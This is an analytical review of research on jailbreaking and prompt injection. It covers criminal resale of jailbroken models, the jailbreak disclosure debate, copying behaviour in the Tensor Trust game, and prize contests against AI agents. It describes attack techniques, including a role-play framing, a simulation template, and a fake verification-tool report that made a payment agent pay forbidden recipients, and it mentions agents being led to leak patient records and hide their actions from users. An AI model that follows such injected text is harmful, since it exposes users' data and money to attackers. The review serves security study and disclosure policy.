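Other research points to resale. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* concludes that by the end of 2025 the market consisted mainly of sellers who jailbreak commercial models, and that few had models of their own. ThreatDown found that three other services, WormGPT, DadGPT and Xanthorox, also depended on mainstream companies. Some of these businesses make money. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed* describes an earlier study in which one service took in more than $28,000 in two months, although the services studied were mostly not very effective.

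Buyers can also run, for free, an open model that somebody has stripped of its safety training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums for the names of such models and collected 16,106 listings. In some of them, skilled users showed people who didn't want to pay for a criminal chatbot how to set up a private one. These users are sharing installation instructions, which no developer can patch.

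Many criminals may not need shared jailbreaks. When Cisco Talos looked at how attackers used AI, it found no elaborate jailbreaks. Most attackers told the model that they had permission, and it complied. One who met a refusal switched to an uncensored model, which did the task. How much they got out of the AI depended largely on their existing skill. These attackers got past the safeguards easily, so a better supply of jailbreaks wouldn't have helped them much. It could matter more for the tasks that developers guard most heavily.

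### Whether to publish

Someone who finds a working jailbreak can publish it, share it within a closed group or report it to the developer. Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, has become the best-known advocate of publishing, and he makes the case by publishing his own jailbreaks. When OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it opened a $500,000 contest for people who reported new risks. Pliny immediately posted his jailbreak on X, which would probably count against him in the contest, according to Dataconomy (2025).

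In July 2026 he took the opposite course. He claimed to have a universal jailbreak and chose not to release it.

The case for withholding a jailbreak is strongest when the method is general and a fix is possible. If a jailbreak unlocks help with weapons on many models, anyone who sees the post can use it until every affected developer has responded. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that even then a quick fix may block only the published wording. Creo and colleagues worry that if ordinary users rarely invent complicated attacks, academic papers describing them could give the public attacks it wouldn't have found alone.

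One argument for publishing a jailbreak is that other people can then test it. A claim to have a universal jailbreak means little until someone else has done so. Keeping the method from the public doesn't stop others from discovering it, and if the finder doesn't tell the developer, nobody will fix it. Publication also puts pressure on a company that might otherwise do nothing. It has less of a downside for a model like GPT-OSS, since people have already downloaded the model and OpenAI can't change their copies.

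Reporting a jailbreak privately should avoid most of this conflict, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that it often doesn't work. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies use bounty schemes that participants must be accepted into, and both require a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

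Other companies may have nobody to receive reports of jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Two years earlier, Shen and colleagues reported their findings to five organisations, including OpenAI, and only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper.

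Developers argue that a confidentiality agreement stops a finder from publishing a jailbreak before there is a fix, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is a serious risk. Google says that a disclosure scheme is unsuited to jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave aren't neutral either, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper is one of the people whose reports went unanswered.

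Their proposal borrows from ordinary software security, where someone who finds a flaw usually keeps it private for a few months and may then publish it. For jailbreaks, they would let researchers describe the method in general terms after a fix or a deadline, but the full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential. An independent body would receive reports, grade them and warn every affected company at once. Anthropic already does part of this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

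This compromise would reduce copying of exact texts more than copying of ideas. A skilled reader may be able to rebuild the attack from a general description, as FAR.AI's own researchers did with public techniques. But it would remove the easiest route, in which a novice pastes a working prompt on the day it appears. It would also let people like Pliny get credit for a discovery without releasing it, if they trust the body doing the grading.

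## Who copies whom: the complete records of one attack game

The database of the online game Tensor Trust contains records that public collections of jailbreaks lack. It includes nearly every attack players made between June 2023 and February 2024, even the failures, with the full text, the time, the result and an anonymous number for each player. The attacks are prompt injections, but the players, like jailbreakers, could either write something new or reuse what had worked for somebody else.

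### How the game worked

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which each player owns a bank account of imaginary money guarded by a language model. The owner picks a secret access code and writes instructions telling the model to reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the code. An attacker submits a text without seeing these instructions, and the game inserts it between their opening and closing parts. If the model replies "access granted" and nothing else, the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the owner's money. If the attack fails, the owner earns a small reward.

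Some attacks, called hijacks, get the model to output the phrase directly. Others, called extractions, get it to reveal the code, which the attacker then enters. Owners could choose among three models, and 78% of attacks on other players were against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The designers set the temperature to zero, so a text that beat a defence once would usually beat it again. One success was therefore stronger evidence that a text worked than one success against an ordinary chatbot would be.

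Each account also had an attack history, where its owner could read every attack, the model's reply, whether the attack had succeeded and how much money it stole. Toyer and colleagues wanted players to use the history to repair their defences, and expected them to try the successful attacks on other accounts too. The game's front page listed recent thefts but not the texts used in them. Players could still share texts outside the game. A launch post by Watkins, Wang and colleagues, also called *Tensor Trust*, invited them to join a Discord server for tips.

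In the first version of their paper (2023), Toyer and colleagues reported that players at the top of the leaderboard were repeatedly using the same attacks on weak accounts. The designers responded by restricting attacks on lower-ranked accounts, for example by banning vowels. This made exact copying harder, so players probably reused texts less often than they would have without the rule.

### Strategies came in waves

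Toyer and colleagues took 3,912 attacks that appeared to have succeeded and used an algorithm to group them by the words they tended to share. They merged similar groups by hand into 16 strategies and charted the most common ones over the first nine weeks. At first most players simply asked or ordered the model to give access. Later a role-play about a sentient door became the leading strategy, followed by a rare word fragment that GPT-3.5 handled strangely. The game's designers say a strategy spreads until most active accounts have a defence against it, and then players need another.

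Some of these ideas came from outside the game. A forum post had already listed the word fragment as one that GPT-3.5 couldn't repeat, and a Twitter user had shown that long runs of one character could disrupt the model's output. One player told the designers that a popular opening phrase came from GPT-4. The first person to use a text in the game may therefore have found it elsewhere.

The waves are consistent with players copying one another, but they don't prove it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern at OpenAI, where researchers trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The attacker found a strategy, succeeded less often as the defender learned to resist it, and moved on to another. It had no community to learn from, and human players could also produce waves if each discovered independently what currently worked.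 To detect copying, researchers have to follow individual texts from one player to the next.

### A comparison for the same player at the same moment

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, did this with all 563,349 attack records. About a quarter were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area. The other 415,644 were attacks by 3,244 players on other people's accounts.

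Busy players receive more attacks, make more attacks and come across more texts in other ways, so simply counting how often players used texts they had received would be misleading. Instead, each time a player received a text for the first time, the researchers drew about five comparison texts. Other players had sent these within the previous 24 hours to accounts with the same model and a similar balance, but the player hadn't already used them and didn't receive them in the following two weeks. The researchers then checked which of the received and comparison texts the player used against somebody else within a week. They left out texts shorter than 40 characters, which were often guesses or bare passwords, and any that contained the target's access code.

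The main analysis uses fixed effects. An event fixed effect limits the comparison to one received text and its five or so counterparts. The player, the moment and the number of attacks the player went on to make are the same for all of them, so a busy week can't be mistaken for copying. A text fixed effect compares the same text between players who received it and players who didn't. This controls for some texts being so good or famous that anyone might use them.

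Neither adjustment can remove a connection between a particular player and a particular text, such as an attacker explaining the trick to the target on Discord. Chen and colleagues checked whether targets also used their attackers' other texts, as they should have if they were learning from the attackers in conversation. Targets used those texts no more often than texts from strangers, though someone could still have shared only the text that worked.

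| What the text did to the player's account | Texts | Player used it within a week | Approximate number used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the defence | 13,839 | 10.0% | 1,380 |
| Revealed the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% | 530 |
| Nearly succeeded | 9,621 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Failed | 215,205 | 0.72% | 1,550 |
| Never reached the player | 1,220,305 | 0.03% | 400 |

Players were about 300 times as likely to use a text that had just broken their own defence as one that had never reached them. After the adjustments, the difference was still between 8.8 and 10.0 percentage points. Of the successful attacks that players reused within two weeks, they reused 81% within a day.

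It is much less certain that merely receiving a text matters. Across all received texts, most of which had failed, the fully adjusted difference was 0.46 points. It fell to 0.25, which is within sampling error of zero, when the comparison included texts that the player received later. For failed attacks alone, the adjusted difference was −0.74 points. That can't be a real drop, because players used the comparison texts only 0.03% of the time. The linear model probably overcorrects for a text's popularity.

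The result for successful attacks is more robust. Chen and colleagues also compared received texts with each other, holding constant the text, the defence it met and the player who sent it. The chance of reuse was still 7.3 percentage points higher after a success than after a failure. In the comparison with texts that never arrived, the estimate for successful attacks fell from 8.8 points to 5.4 when they dropped pairs of players who had attacked each other at least five times, so part of the copying took place within rivalries.

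The last column of the table shows that players reused more failed attacks than successful ones. Each failed attack had only a tiny chance of being reused, but there were far more of them. Some had presumably failed against one good defence but looked promising against others. The researchers also classified each text by its result the first time a player received it, so a text that failed once and broke into the same account a day later still counts as a failure.

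### Players copied what paid

*Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes culture as changing through new variants, their transmission from person to person, and the greater success of some variants than others. Researchers in that field distinguish conformist copying, in which people adopt whatever is common, from payoff-biased copying, in which they adopt whatever brings rewards. Tensor Trust's players mostly did the second. At times when more people were using a given text, its recipients were less likely to reuse it, which is the opposite of conformity. (They may also have guessed that other accounts had a defence against it by then.)

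The game also allows an unusual test of what players counted as a reward. Sometimes the model replied "access granted" and then added more text, perhaps an offer to help. This near-miss looks like a success, but the game scores it as a failure and the attacker gets nothing. Chen and colleagues had an assistant who didn't know the study's purpose read 104 such replies. The assistant judged that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did.

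Players reused near-misses about as rarely as ordinary failures. They reused 1.0% of near-misses, and after adjustment this rate was half a percentage point below the rate for ordinary failures, a difference whose margin of error includes zero. After 58% of near-misses, the same attacker broke into the account within an hour, nearly always with a different text. The target then had both texts in the attack history, and reused the successful one 18% of the time and the near-miss 1.4% of the time.

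Extractions show the same preference. The game scores the text that reveals a code as a failure, because the theft happens only when the attacker enters the code. Targets reused the extraction text 9.5% of the time when the attacker entered the code within an hour, compared with 3.0% when no theft followed in that hour. Players evidently understood that the text had cost them money even though the game had scored it as a failure.

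Players still seem to have learned something from near-misses. Chen and colleagues grouped texts into families of near-copies by how many five-character sequences they shared. After a near-miss, players were 2.2 points more likely than after a failure to use a different text from the same family, about the same increase as after a success. They may have recognised a good idea that needed fixing. But when the researchers counted only variants that nobody had used before, the increase after a near-miss was 1.0 points and not statistically significant.

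The game displayed a score next to every reply. Players who ignored near-misses relied on this score, and it's hard to know what they would have done without it. Someone copying a jailbreak from a forum has only a screenshot and the poster's claim that it worked, so copying outside the game is likely to be less accurate.

### The copiers were already attackers

Players who were robbed by a successful attack were as likely to attack somebody in the following week as players who received a failed attack. Those who did attack were 31 percentage points more likely to reuse the text they had received if it had succeeded.

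Chen and colleagues then divided players by how many attacks they had made in the week before they received a text.

| Attacks on others in the previous week | Extra chance of reuse after a success, compared with a failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 points |
| 1 to 9 | 4.5 points |
| 10 to 49 | 8.2 points |
| 50 or more | 17.4 points |

Recent activity mattered more than experience, as a player's lifetime total of attacks made little difference once the researchers had accounted for those in the previous week. Recently active players may simply have had more opportunity, since someone who makes 50 attacks a week has many more chances to paste in a text than someone who makes five. They could also have been paying more attention. Players who had been active in the hour before an attack arrived were far more likely to reuse it if it succeeded, and they were also the most likely to have seen it,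 although the database doesn't record who opened the attack history.

Only 77 of the 3,244 attackers (2.4%) had received an attack before making their first, which is strong evidence that players didn't start attacking because of what they found in their attack history. Because there were so few, they are weak evidence of how newcomers react to seeing an attack. For their first attack, six of those 77 (8%) used a text they had received, but the numbers are too small to mean much. The inactive players in the table are better evidence, since they received 44% of the texts and hardly ever reused one, whether it had worked or not.

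Revenge explains only part of the copying. In a third of the cases, the player's targets included the person who had sent the text. In the rest, the player used it only against other people.

### Why copied attacks did better

Chen and colleagues also traced the attack texts back to where they had appeared before. They examined 300,092 attacks, of which 18,817 were successful hijacks, again leaving out short texts and stolen codes.

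| Where the attacker's text had been | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker had received the same text before using it | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Attacker had received a near-copy before using it | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Others had used it, but the attacker hadn't received it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| New to the game | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |

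Texts that attackers had received before sending them made up less than a tenth of the attacks but almost a quarter of the successes. They succeeded four times as often as new texts. Selection can produce this gap even when every player is equally able, so the gap alone doesn't show that players who learn from others become better attackers.

Suppose that one new text in ten has a 25% chance of breaking an account and the other nine each have a 2% chance. New texts then succeed 4.3% of the time on average. Suppose also that players copy only texts they have just seen succeed. The good texts are a tenth of the total but produce 58% of the successes, so 58% of the copied texts are good ones, and copies succeed 15.4% of the time. This made-up example assumes that no player has any skill, yet its rates are close to the game's 4.1% for new texts and 16.4% for copies.

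The general rule is short. If the chance of success varies between texts with mean *m* and variance *v*, a text that has just succeeded once will succeed again with an average probability of

*m* + *v*/*m*

The second term is the benefit of copying a success instead of trying something at random. If all texts are equally good, *v* is zero and a player gains nothing by copying. The more the texts differ in quality, the more a player learns from watching one succeed.

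The third row of the table supports this explanation. The attackers in that row had never received the text, yet they succeeded 14.6% of the time, almost as often as those who had. Both groups used a text that someone else had already used. Some attackers in the third row may have got it from Discord or a website, and others may have written the same words independently. Either way, a text that a second person uses is much better than the average new one.

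Selection continues after a player has copied a text. The researchers found 3,896 cases in which a player received a text and later used it. These cases account for 26,679 attacks, an average of nearly seven each. Players presumably kept using the texts that worked and dropped the rest, which raises the success rate per attack.

Skill may still explain part of the gap. The heaviest attackers did most of the copying, and they may also have been better at choosing weak accounts or at judging which text suited which defence. The table doesn't separate these possibilities. A fairer test would compare each player's copied and new texts against similar defences.

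It is also hard to say how much of the game's success came from copying. The 23.2% figure is based only on the order of events, and a player who received a text before using it may have learned it elsewhere. The share would rise to 52% if every text that other players had used first, and every near-copy of a received text, counted as copied. Nearly half of the successful hijacks used texts that were new to the game, so inventing texts, or at least importing them, was as important as copying. Copying did save effort, because players needed about 25 attacks for each success with new texts, compared with six with texts they had received.

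### Short chains

A player's victim can use the same text on another victim, and so on. The longest chain in the records ran through seven players, but long chains were rare. In 82% of the 3,896 cases, the player got the text from someone who hadn't received it from anybody.

The chains were short because each copier created too few new copiers to keep them going. A player who copied a text made nearly seven attacks with it, and on average about one succeeded. Victims reused about one successful attack in ten, so each copier created between 0.1 and 0.2 new copiers through the attack history.

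The most widely reused texts spread because somebody sent them to many players. One version of the door role-play reached 302 players and broke 61% of their accounts, and 38 of those players reused it within a week. A text made mostly of repeated characters reached 131 players, and 38 reused it too. The waves that the designers saw therefore can't have come mainly from exact copies passing from victim to victim in long chains. A few busy attackers reaching many accounts, players rewriting one another's ideas, and tips from outside the game probably contributed more.

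### Repairing the defence

Chen and colleagues found 12,531 occasions on which a family of attacks broke an account for the first time. Most of these accounts had little use, and the owner came back within a week in only 27% of cases. Of the owners who did return, 78% had changed their defence by the end of the week, 42% had tested the attack on it, and 45% had used the attack on someone else. (This last figure is much higher than the 10% reported earlier because it covers only owners who returned and includes near-copies.)

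The 78% overstates the effect of the break-in, because active players often change their defences anyway. A break-in raised the chance of a new defence within a day by only 3.3 percentage points compared with a failed attack on the same player, counting players who never returned. That comparison probably understates the effect. Attackers often fail once or twice before they succeed, so a new defence prompted by a break-in can also come within a day of a failed attack.

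The repairs appear to have worked. Chen and colleagues measured how often the same family of attacks succeeded against an account before and after its owner changed the defence. They compared this change with the change against all other accounts over the same period, in case the attacks were becoming less effective overall. The success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more for the account with the new defence than for the others (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 36.2).

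This estimate comes from only 203 break-ins, because the same family had to attack both the repaired account and others, before and after the repair. It may be too high if players tend to change their defences after an unlucky run, since their results would have improved somewhat anyway. But the gap is large, and accounts whose owners changed nothing still lost to the same family 55% of the time.

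The size of the improvement depended on how closely the later attacks resembled the original.

| Later attacks counted | Extra fall in success after a repair |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same text | 47.4 points |
| Very close copies | 37.8 points |
| Near-copies, as in the main analysis | 24.5 points |
| Looser copies | 16.5 points |

Players apparently got better at blocking the wording they had seen than at blocking the idea behind it. OpenAI's 2023 patch against famous jailbreaks had the same weakness.

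### Showing the technique without the text

An attack history helps both defenders and attackers. Chen and colleagues propose that a system could describe the technique and the instruction it defeated without reproducing the attack, or could release the attack text only after the owner has changed the defence. Their proposal resembles Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan for disclosing jailbreaks.

Withholding the text might have prevented roughly 3,300 successful hijacks, or 17% of the game's total. This estimate assumes that the players who used received texts would have made the same number of attacks with new ones, and would have succeeded 4.1% of the time instead of 16.4%. The true effect on exact copying would probably be smaller, because some players would find a good text on Discord or rebuild one from the description. The number of attacks might not fall at all, since what players received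 affected only which text they chose.

Defenders would also lose something, because two in five returning owners tested the attack family on their own defence, and they couldn't do that with a summary. Chen and colleagues also suggest a way around this, which is to let owners run the attack against a revised defence without being able to copy the text. This seems the most promising of their ideas because it keeps the part of the history that is most useful to a defender and removes the part that an attacker can paste. However, an owner who controls the model's instructions might be able to make the model repeat the hidden text.

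They also suggest watching for accounts that make many attacks and have recently received a successful one. This would place no burden on defenders, and it fits the finding that the most active players do most of the copying. An attacker could get around it by opening a second account.

Nobody has tested any of these designs. An experiment could show some owners the full text, others a summary and others the text after a delay, then measure their repairs and their later attacks. It could also test whether players reuse a successful attack because they have learned that it works or simply because they are reacting to the loss, which is impossible to tell from the game's records.

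### Newer models and other settings

The models in Tensor Trust are more than three years old. Toyer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 18% of a test set of hijacks from the game, chosen from those that had fooled at least two of the game's three models. GPT-4, which wasn't one of the three, resisted 84%. In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the small model GPT-5 Mini resisted 76% to 86% of Tensor Trust attacks, depending on where the defence's instructions were placed, and a version with extra training resisted 91% to 94%.

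Such tests replay old texts, so they are easier for a model than facing a person who adapts. When Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, had people attack the same two models and adjust as they went, the figures were 63.8% and 88.2%. Even the old texts still work well against weaker models. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that unprotected open models typically resist roughly 30% of hijacks and 15% to 20% of extractions.

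Stronger models should make successful attacks rarer and each one more valuable to copy. If only one text in a hundred has a 25% chance of working and the rest have a 0.1% chance, a new text succeeds 0.35% of the time, while one that has just worked succeeds again 18% of the time. That is an advantage of about fifty to one, instead of four to one. But players would see far fewer successes to learn from, and a developer that trains its model against reported attacks can make a copied text useless before it spreads far. In Tensor Trust, each player had to repair their own account, so a text that one player had blocked still worked on others.

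Only some of the attacks worked on other products in 2023. Toyer and colleagues adapted three to make ChatGPT, Claude and Bard tell a joke they normally refused to tell. One worked reliably on all three chatbots, and the other two did no better than adding irrelevant text. To get bomb-making instructions from Bing Chat, the researchers had to combine text from the game with a jailbreak they wrote themselves.

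The game's rewards limit the conclusions more than the age of its models does. Tensor Trust invites players to rob each other and rewards them for it. Nobody invites the owner of a customer-service chatbot to reuse the attacks in its logs, and the owner would usually gain nothing by trying them on another company. This owner resembles the inactive players, who almost never reused the attacks they received. Members of a jailbreaking forum are more like the players who made 50 attacks a week. They are already looking for something to try, so a text that has visibly worked is worth copying at once.

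## Prize competitions: who finds the successful attacks

Tensor Trust's players stole imaginary money from one another, while other contests pay real money to people who break a prepared target. Several organisers have published how many people entered, how often they tried and how often they succeeded. Researchers can use these records to check whether a small group of experts finds most of the successful attacks. In some contests a small group does find most of them, but the most active entrants also make most of the attempts, and some people win many times with one idea.

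### Six contests

Most of the contests target AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a payment system.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, an early large competition held in 2023. Entrants tried to get one of three models to print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which teams emailed a simulated assistant. An attack succeeded only if the email got past the defences and the assistant then sent a specified message to the right address.

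*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in attacking AI agents, which the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. In one scenario, entrants had to get an agent acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. They could type into the chat or use indirect prompt injection, which places the attacker's text in material the agent reads, such as a log file. A later Gray Swan contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), allowed only indirect injection. Most of its scenarios also required the agent to hide what it had done from the user in its final reply.

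*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the logs of ai_gon3_rogu3, a capture-the-flag contest that ran for ten days in September 2025. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a contest to make a simulated bank's payment agent send money where it shouldn't. The agent could pay anyone at Level 1 and only recipients on an approved list at Levels 2 to 4. At Level 5 it had no permission to pay at all.

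| Contest | Entrants | Attempts | Targets | Prizes | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 | 10 challenges, 3 models | $37,500 | 9 challenges beaten |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 621, in 292 teams | 370,724 | 40 combinations of task, model and defence | Cash | About 3,000 |
| 2025 agent contest | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | 44 scenarios, 22 models | $171,800 | Over 62,000 |
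| Indirect injection contest | 464 | 271,588 | 41 scenarios, 13 models | $40,000 | 8,648 |
| ai_gon3_rogu3 | 504, of whom 217 solved something | 2,116 challenge launches | 11 challenges | Not reported | 1,772 solves |
| APort Vault | 1,128 sessions | 4,371 | 5 levels | $6,500 | $5,000 top prize unclaimed |

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each of the two Gray Swan contests. Zou and colleagues also report an average success rate of 12.7% per user session for the 2025 contest. On that measure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

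Entrants also choose which attempts to send to the judges, so the submitted attacks alone make them look much better than they were. In HackAPrompt, 7.7% of the prompts people tried on the practice page worked, compared with 83.2% of those they formally submitted. In the indirect injection contest, entrants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to ask for a verdict. They asked for 67,634 verdicts, and about 13% of those attempts succeeded.

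### Entrants go where the points are

GPT-3 received only 10% of the practice prompts in HackAPrompt, though the organisers had expected it to be the most popular target because it was the default choice and had fewer defences than ChatGPT. A success against ChatGPT earned double points, and the best entry using FLAN-T5, an open model, won a separate $2,000 prize. Longer prompts also scored less, and Schulhoff and colleagues saw prompts get shorter as the deadline approached. Some teams built tools to share prompts among their members and partly automate shortening them.

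LLMail-Inject rewarded speed and difficulty. The first team to beat a target got full points, and each later team got about 5% less, down to a floor of 75%. Each new solution also cut the target's value by 15% for every team that had already solved it, so a target beaten by ten teams was worth about a fifth of its original value. A team that told its rivals how it had won would therefore have lowered its own score. Rules like these should lead to less copying between people than on a forum, and more reuse of an attack by the team that found it.

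Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, including $200 for the shortest working prompt on each challenge. Anyone who found a shorter one took over the prize. The overall ranking, worth $8,000 to the winner, also took length into account. People with a working prompt therefore had good reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of it, which raises the success rate even though the target is no weaker.

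This may explain why, on one task, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 43.7% of the time with a defence switched on but only 28.8% of the time without one. It is more likely that different people attacked the two versions, or that they resubmitted winning prompts more often on one of them, than that the defence made the model easier to fool.

The 2025 agent contest had separate prizes for the most breaks, for speed and for breaking a target first. A prize for the most breaks encourages people to reuse a successful text on many targets, while a prize for the first break encourages them to try targets that nobody has broken. The same entrants could therefore look repetitive or inventive depending on which prize they wanted.

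People in APort Vault didn't choose levels by prize money alone. The prize for Level 5 was ten times the prize for Level 3, but Level 5 drew only about one and a half times as many attempts. More than a third of all attempts were at the two practice levels, which paid nothing.

### What bounties can show

Developers also pay bounties to people who find ways to break their products. Bozdemir and colleagues see these bounties as a complement to contests, since bounties reveal faults in systems that people use, while capture-the-flag contests show how skill varies among players.

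A bounty normally pays for findings that are new to the developer, so an attacker has less reason to submit 60 versions of one attack. The prize structure also favours people with time to spare, because someone may work for weeks and earn nothing.

OpenAI and Anthropic attach confidentiality agreements to their bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, which make it hard to learn from those bounties who succeeds. Even a list of payments would identify only the winners and wouldn't show how many people tried or how many attempts they made. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in thousands of hours of red teaming, but the hours alone don't show how many people took part or how skilled they were. Two thousand hours could be one hour each from 2,000 beginners or a year's work by one expert, and the expert's year would be a much harder test.

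### Fifty people and most of the breaks

In the indirect injection contest, the top 50 of the 464 entrants made about 88% of the attempts and about 88% of the successful attacks. If everyone had been equally able and equally active, the top 50 would have had only about 15% of the successes, by chance.

If the same 50 people led both rankings, they averaged nearly 4,800 attempts and 150 breaks each, while everyone else averaged about 80 attempts and between two and three breaks. Both groups would then have succeeded on 3.2% of their attempts. Dziemian and colleagues take the concentration as a sign that a small group of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. The totals fit equally well with the simpler explanation that a small group tried about 60 times as often as the rest.

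But equal success rates wouldn't prove equal skill. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an expert who attacked only Opus could have a lower success rate than a beginner who attacked only Gemini. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each person, but participants could still learn by trial which models were easier to break. Skilled people may also make more attempts, because success gives them a reason to continue. The top 50 by attempts and the top 50 by breaks may not be the same people.

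The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have the full records and could fit the player-level model described earlier, which estimates each player's ability and each target's difficulty together. Doing so could settle much of this.

In these records, success varied less with the strategy than with the target model. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, whose success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3%. The best strategy therefore succeeded less than three times as often as the worst, whereas success rates differed seventeenfold between the most and least resistant models. Most attempts combined several strategies, which would blur the differences between strategies. Still, knowing a good strategy evidently wasn't enough, and much of any advantage must have come from how people carried it out or where they used it.

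### One discovery, many wins

Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical successful attacks. The attacks in each group differed by only a sentence or a few words and worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all submitted by one person and built on one template that presented the situation as a simulation. The template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other groups also came from one person each.

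On a leaderboard that counts breaks, this person has 63 successes, though they may have had only one good idea. The organisers removed only exact copies aimed at the same model in the same scenario. The person still deserves credit for recognising that the template was general and adapting it to each scenario.

The fifth group, by contrast, contained 19 similar attacks from nine people, who may have copied one another or learned the technique from the same place before the contest.

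Repetition was even more important in APort Vault. After the live event, Uchibeke replayed the attacks against 14 models. Each attack ran twice on most models, once with only the attacker's final message and once with all of the attacker's messages in order. In 76,842 replay runs at Levels 2 to 4, the models made 140 payments to forbidden recipients. These weren't wins by people in the live contest. All 140 came from 24 of the 790 sessions at those levels, and one session produced 67.

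Each attempt ran on many models, so it can count several times here. But no attempt produced more than six forbidden payments, and the published breakdown implies that the session with 67 contained at least 20 separate attempts that worked on some model. Whoever ran that session had found something effective and kept using it.

One trick produced 112 of the 140 forbidden payments (80%). In 103 attempts from eight sessions, the attacker's message included a fake report from the bank's own verification tool that the recipient had already passed a check. These attempts worked in 7.7% of the replays that included the whole conversation, but in only one of 532 replays of the final message alone. Uchibeke doesn't trace how the trick came to appear in eight sessions. One person may have opened several of them, or people may have shared the trick, so a single discovery may account for all 112 payments.

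In LLMail-Inject, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many attempts each successful team made on a target before first beating it. Against a text filter, teams averaged 89 attempts, with a standard deviation of 426. If every team had the same fixed chance on every attempt, the standard deviation would be about the same as the average. It was nearly five times as large, because some wins came almost at once and others took hundreds or thousands of attempts.

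Differences in ability would produce a spread like this, but so would reuse. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that teams often worked on one target until they had a good attack and then took it to others, where it might succeed on the first try. They therefore preferred to measure difficulty by the share of teams that eventually beat a target, which counts each team only once. (The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate how much effort a typical team would need.)

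### Better evidence of skill

To find lasting differences between people, a contest should give everyone the same targets and count each target once. The ai_gon3_rogu3 contest came close to this design. Of the 217 people who solved at least one challenge, 72 solved all 11 and accounted for 45% of the solves. Successes were much less concentrated than in the indirect injection contest, largely because nobody could score more than 11.

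Players were less sharply divided than Bozdemir and colleagues suggest when they describe an elite that solved everything and many players who solved very little. The median active player solved 10 challenges, and the 93 who solved fewer than 10 averaged about five. Another 287 people registered but never solved anything, and some of them may not have tried.

The last challenge separated players much better. Players had to get private performance reviews out of a system with several layers of access control. Judging by the published totals, 123 players solved all ten other challenges. All 123 tried the last one, and 72 (59%) solved it. Of the 47 other players who tried it, only two succeeded.

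Luck can't plausibly produce a gap that large, so success on the other challenges predicted success on this one. Effort could still explain some of the gap, since players who had finished ten challenges had already shown they would spend time on the contest. Friends could also have shared solutions. The logs record launches and solves but not how many messages a player sent, so a player who needed five messages looks the same as one who needed 500.

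Nasr and colleagues compared individual contestants with an automated search, in which a model repeatedly rewrote attacks based on feedback, on the 29 scenarios that their contest and the search had in common. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, the search in 69%, and the other two people in less than 69%. Together, all the contestants broke every scenario.

The comparison included only three people, so it is weak evidence of how a typical expert would do, and the best person and the search differed by only about two scenarios. The search also had a single run of up to 800 attempts per scenario, while people could divide their effort as they liked. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would improve the search considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run. A crowd already has this benefit because hundreds of people start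 from different ideas.

### A steady total can hide learning

For every model in the indirect injection contest, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so the ten-thousandth attempt was about as likely to succeed as the thousandth.

Success climbed more and more slowly in the earlier experiments because they counted how many requests had succeeded at least once, and that number must level off as the easy requests run out. The contest counted every different text that worked, so people could break the same model in the same scenario again and again. Under that count, a constant chance of success per attempt would produce a straight line.

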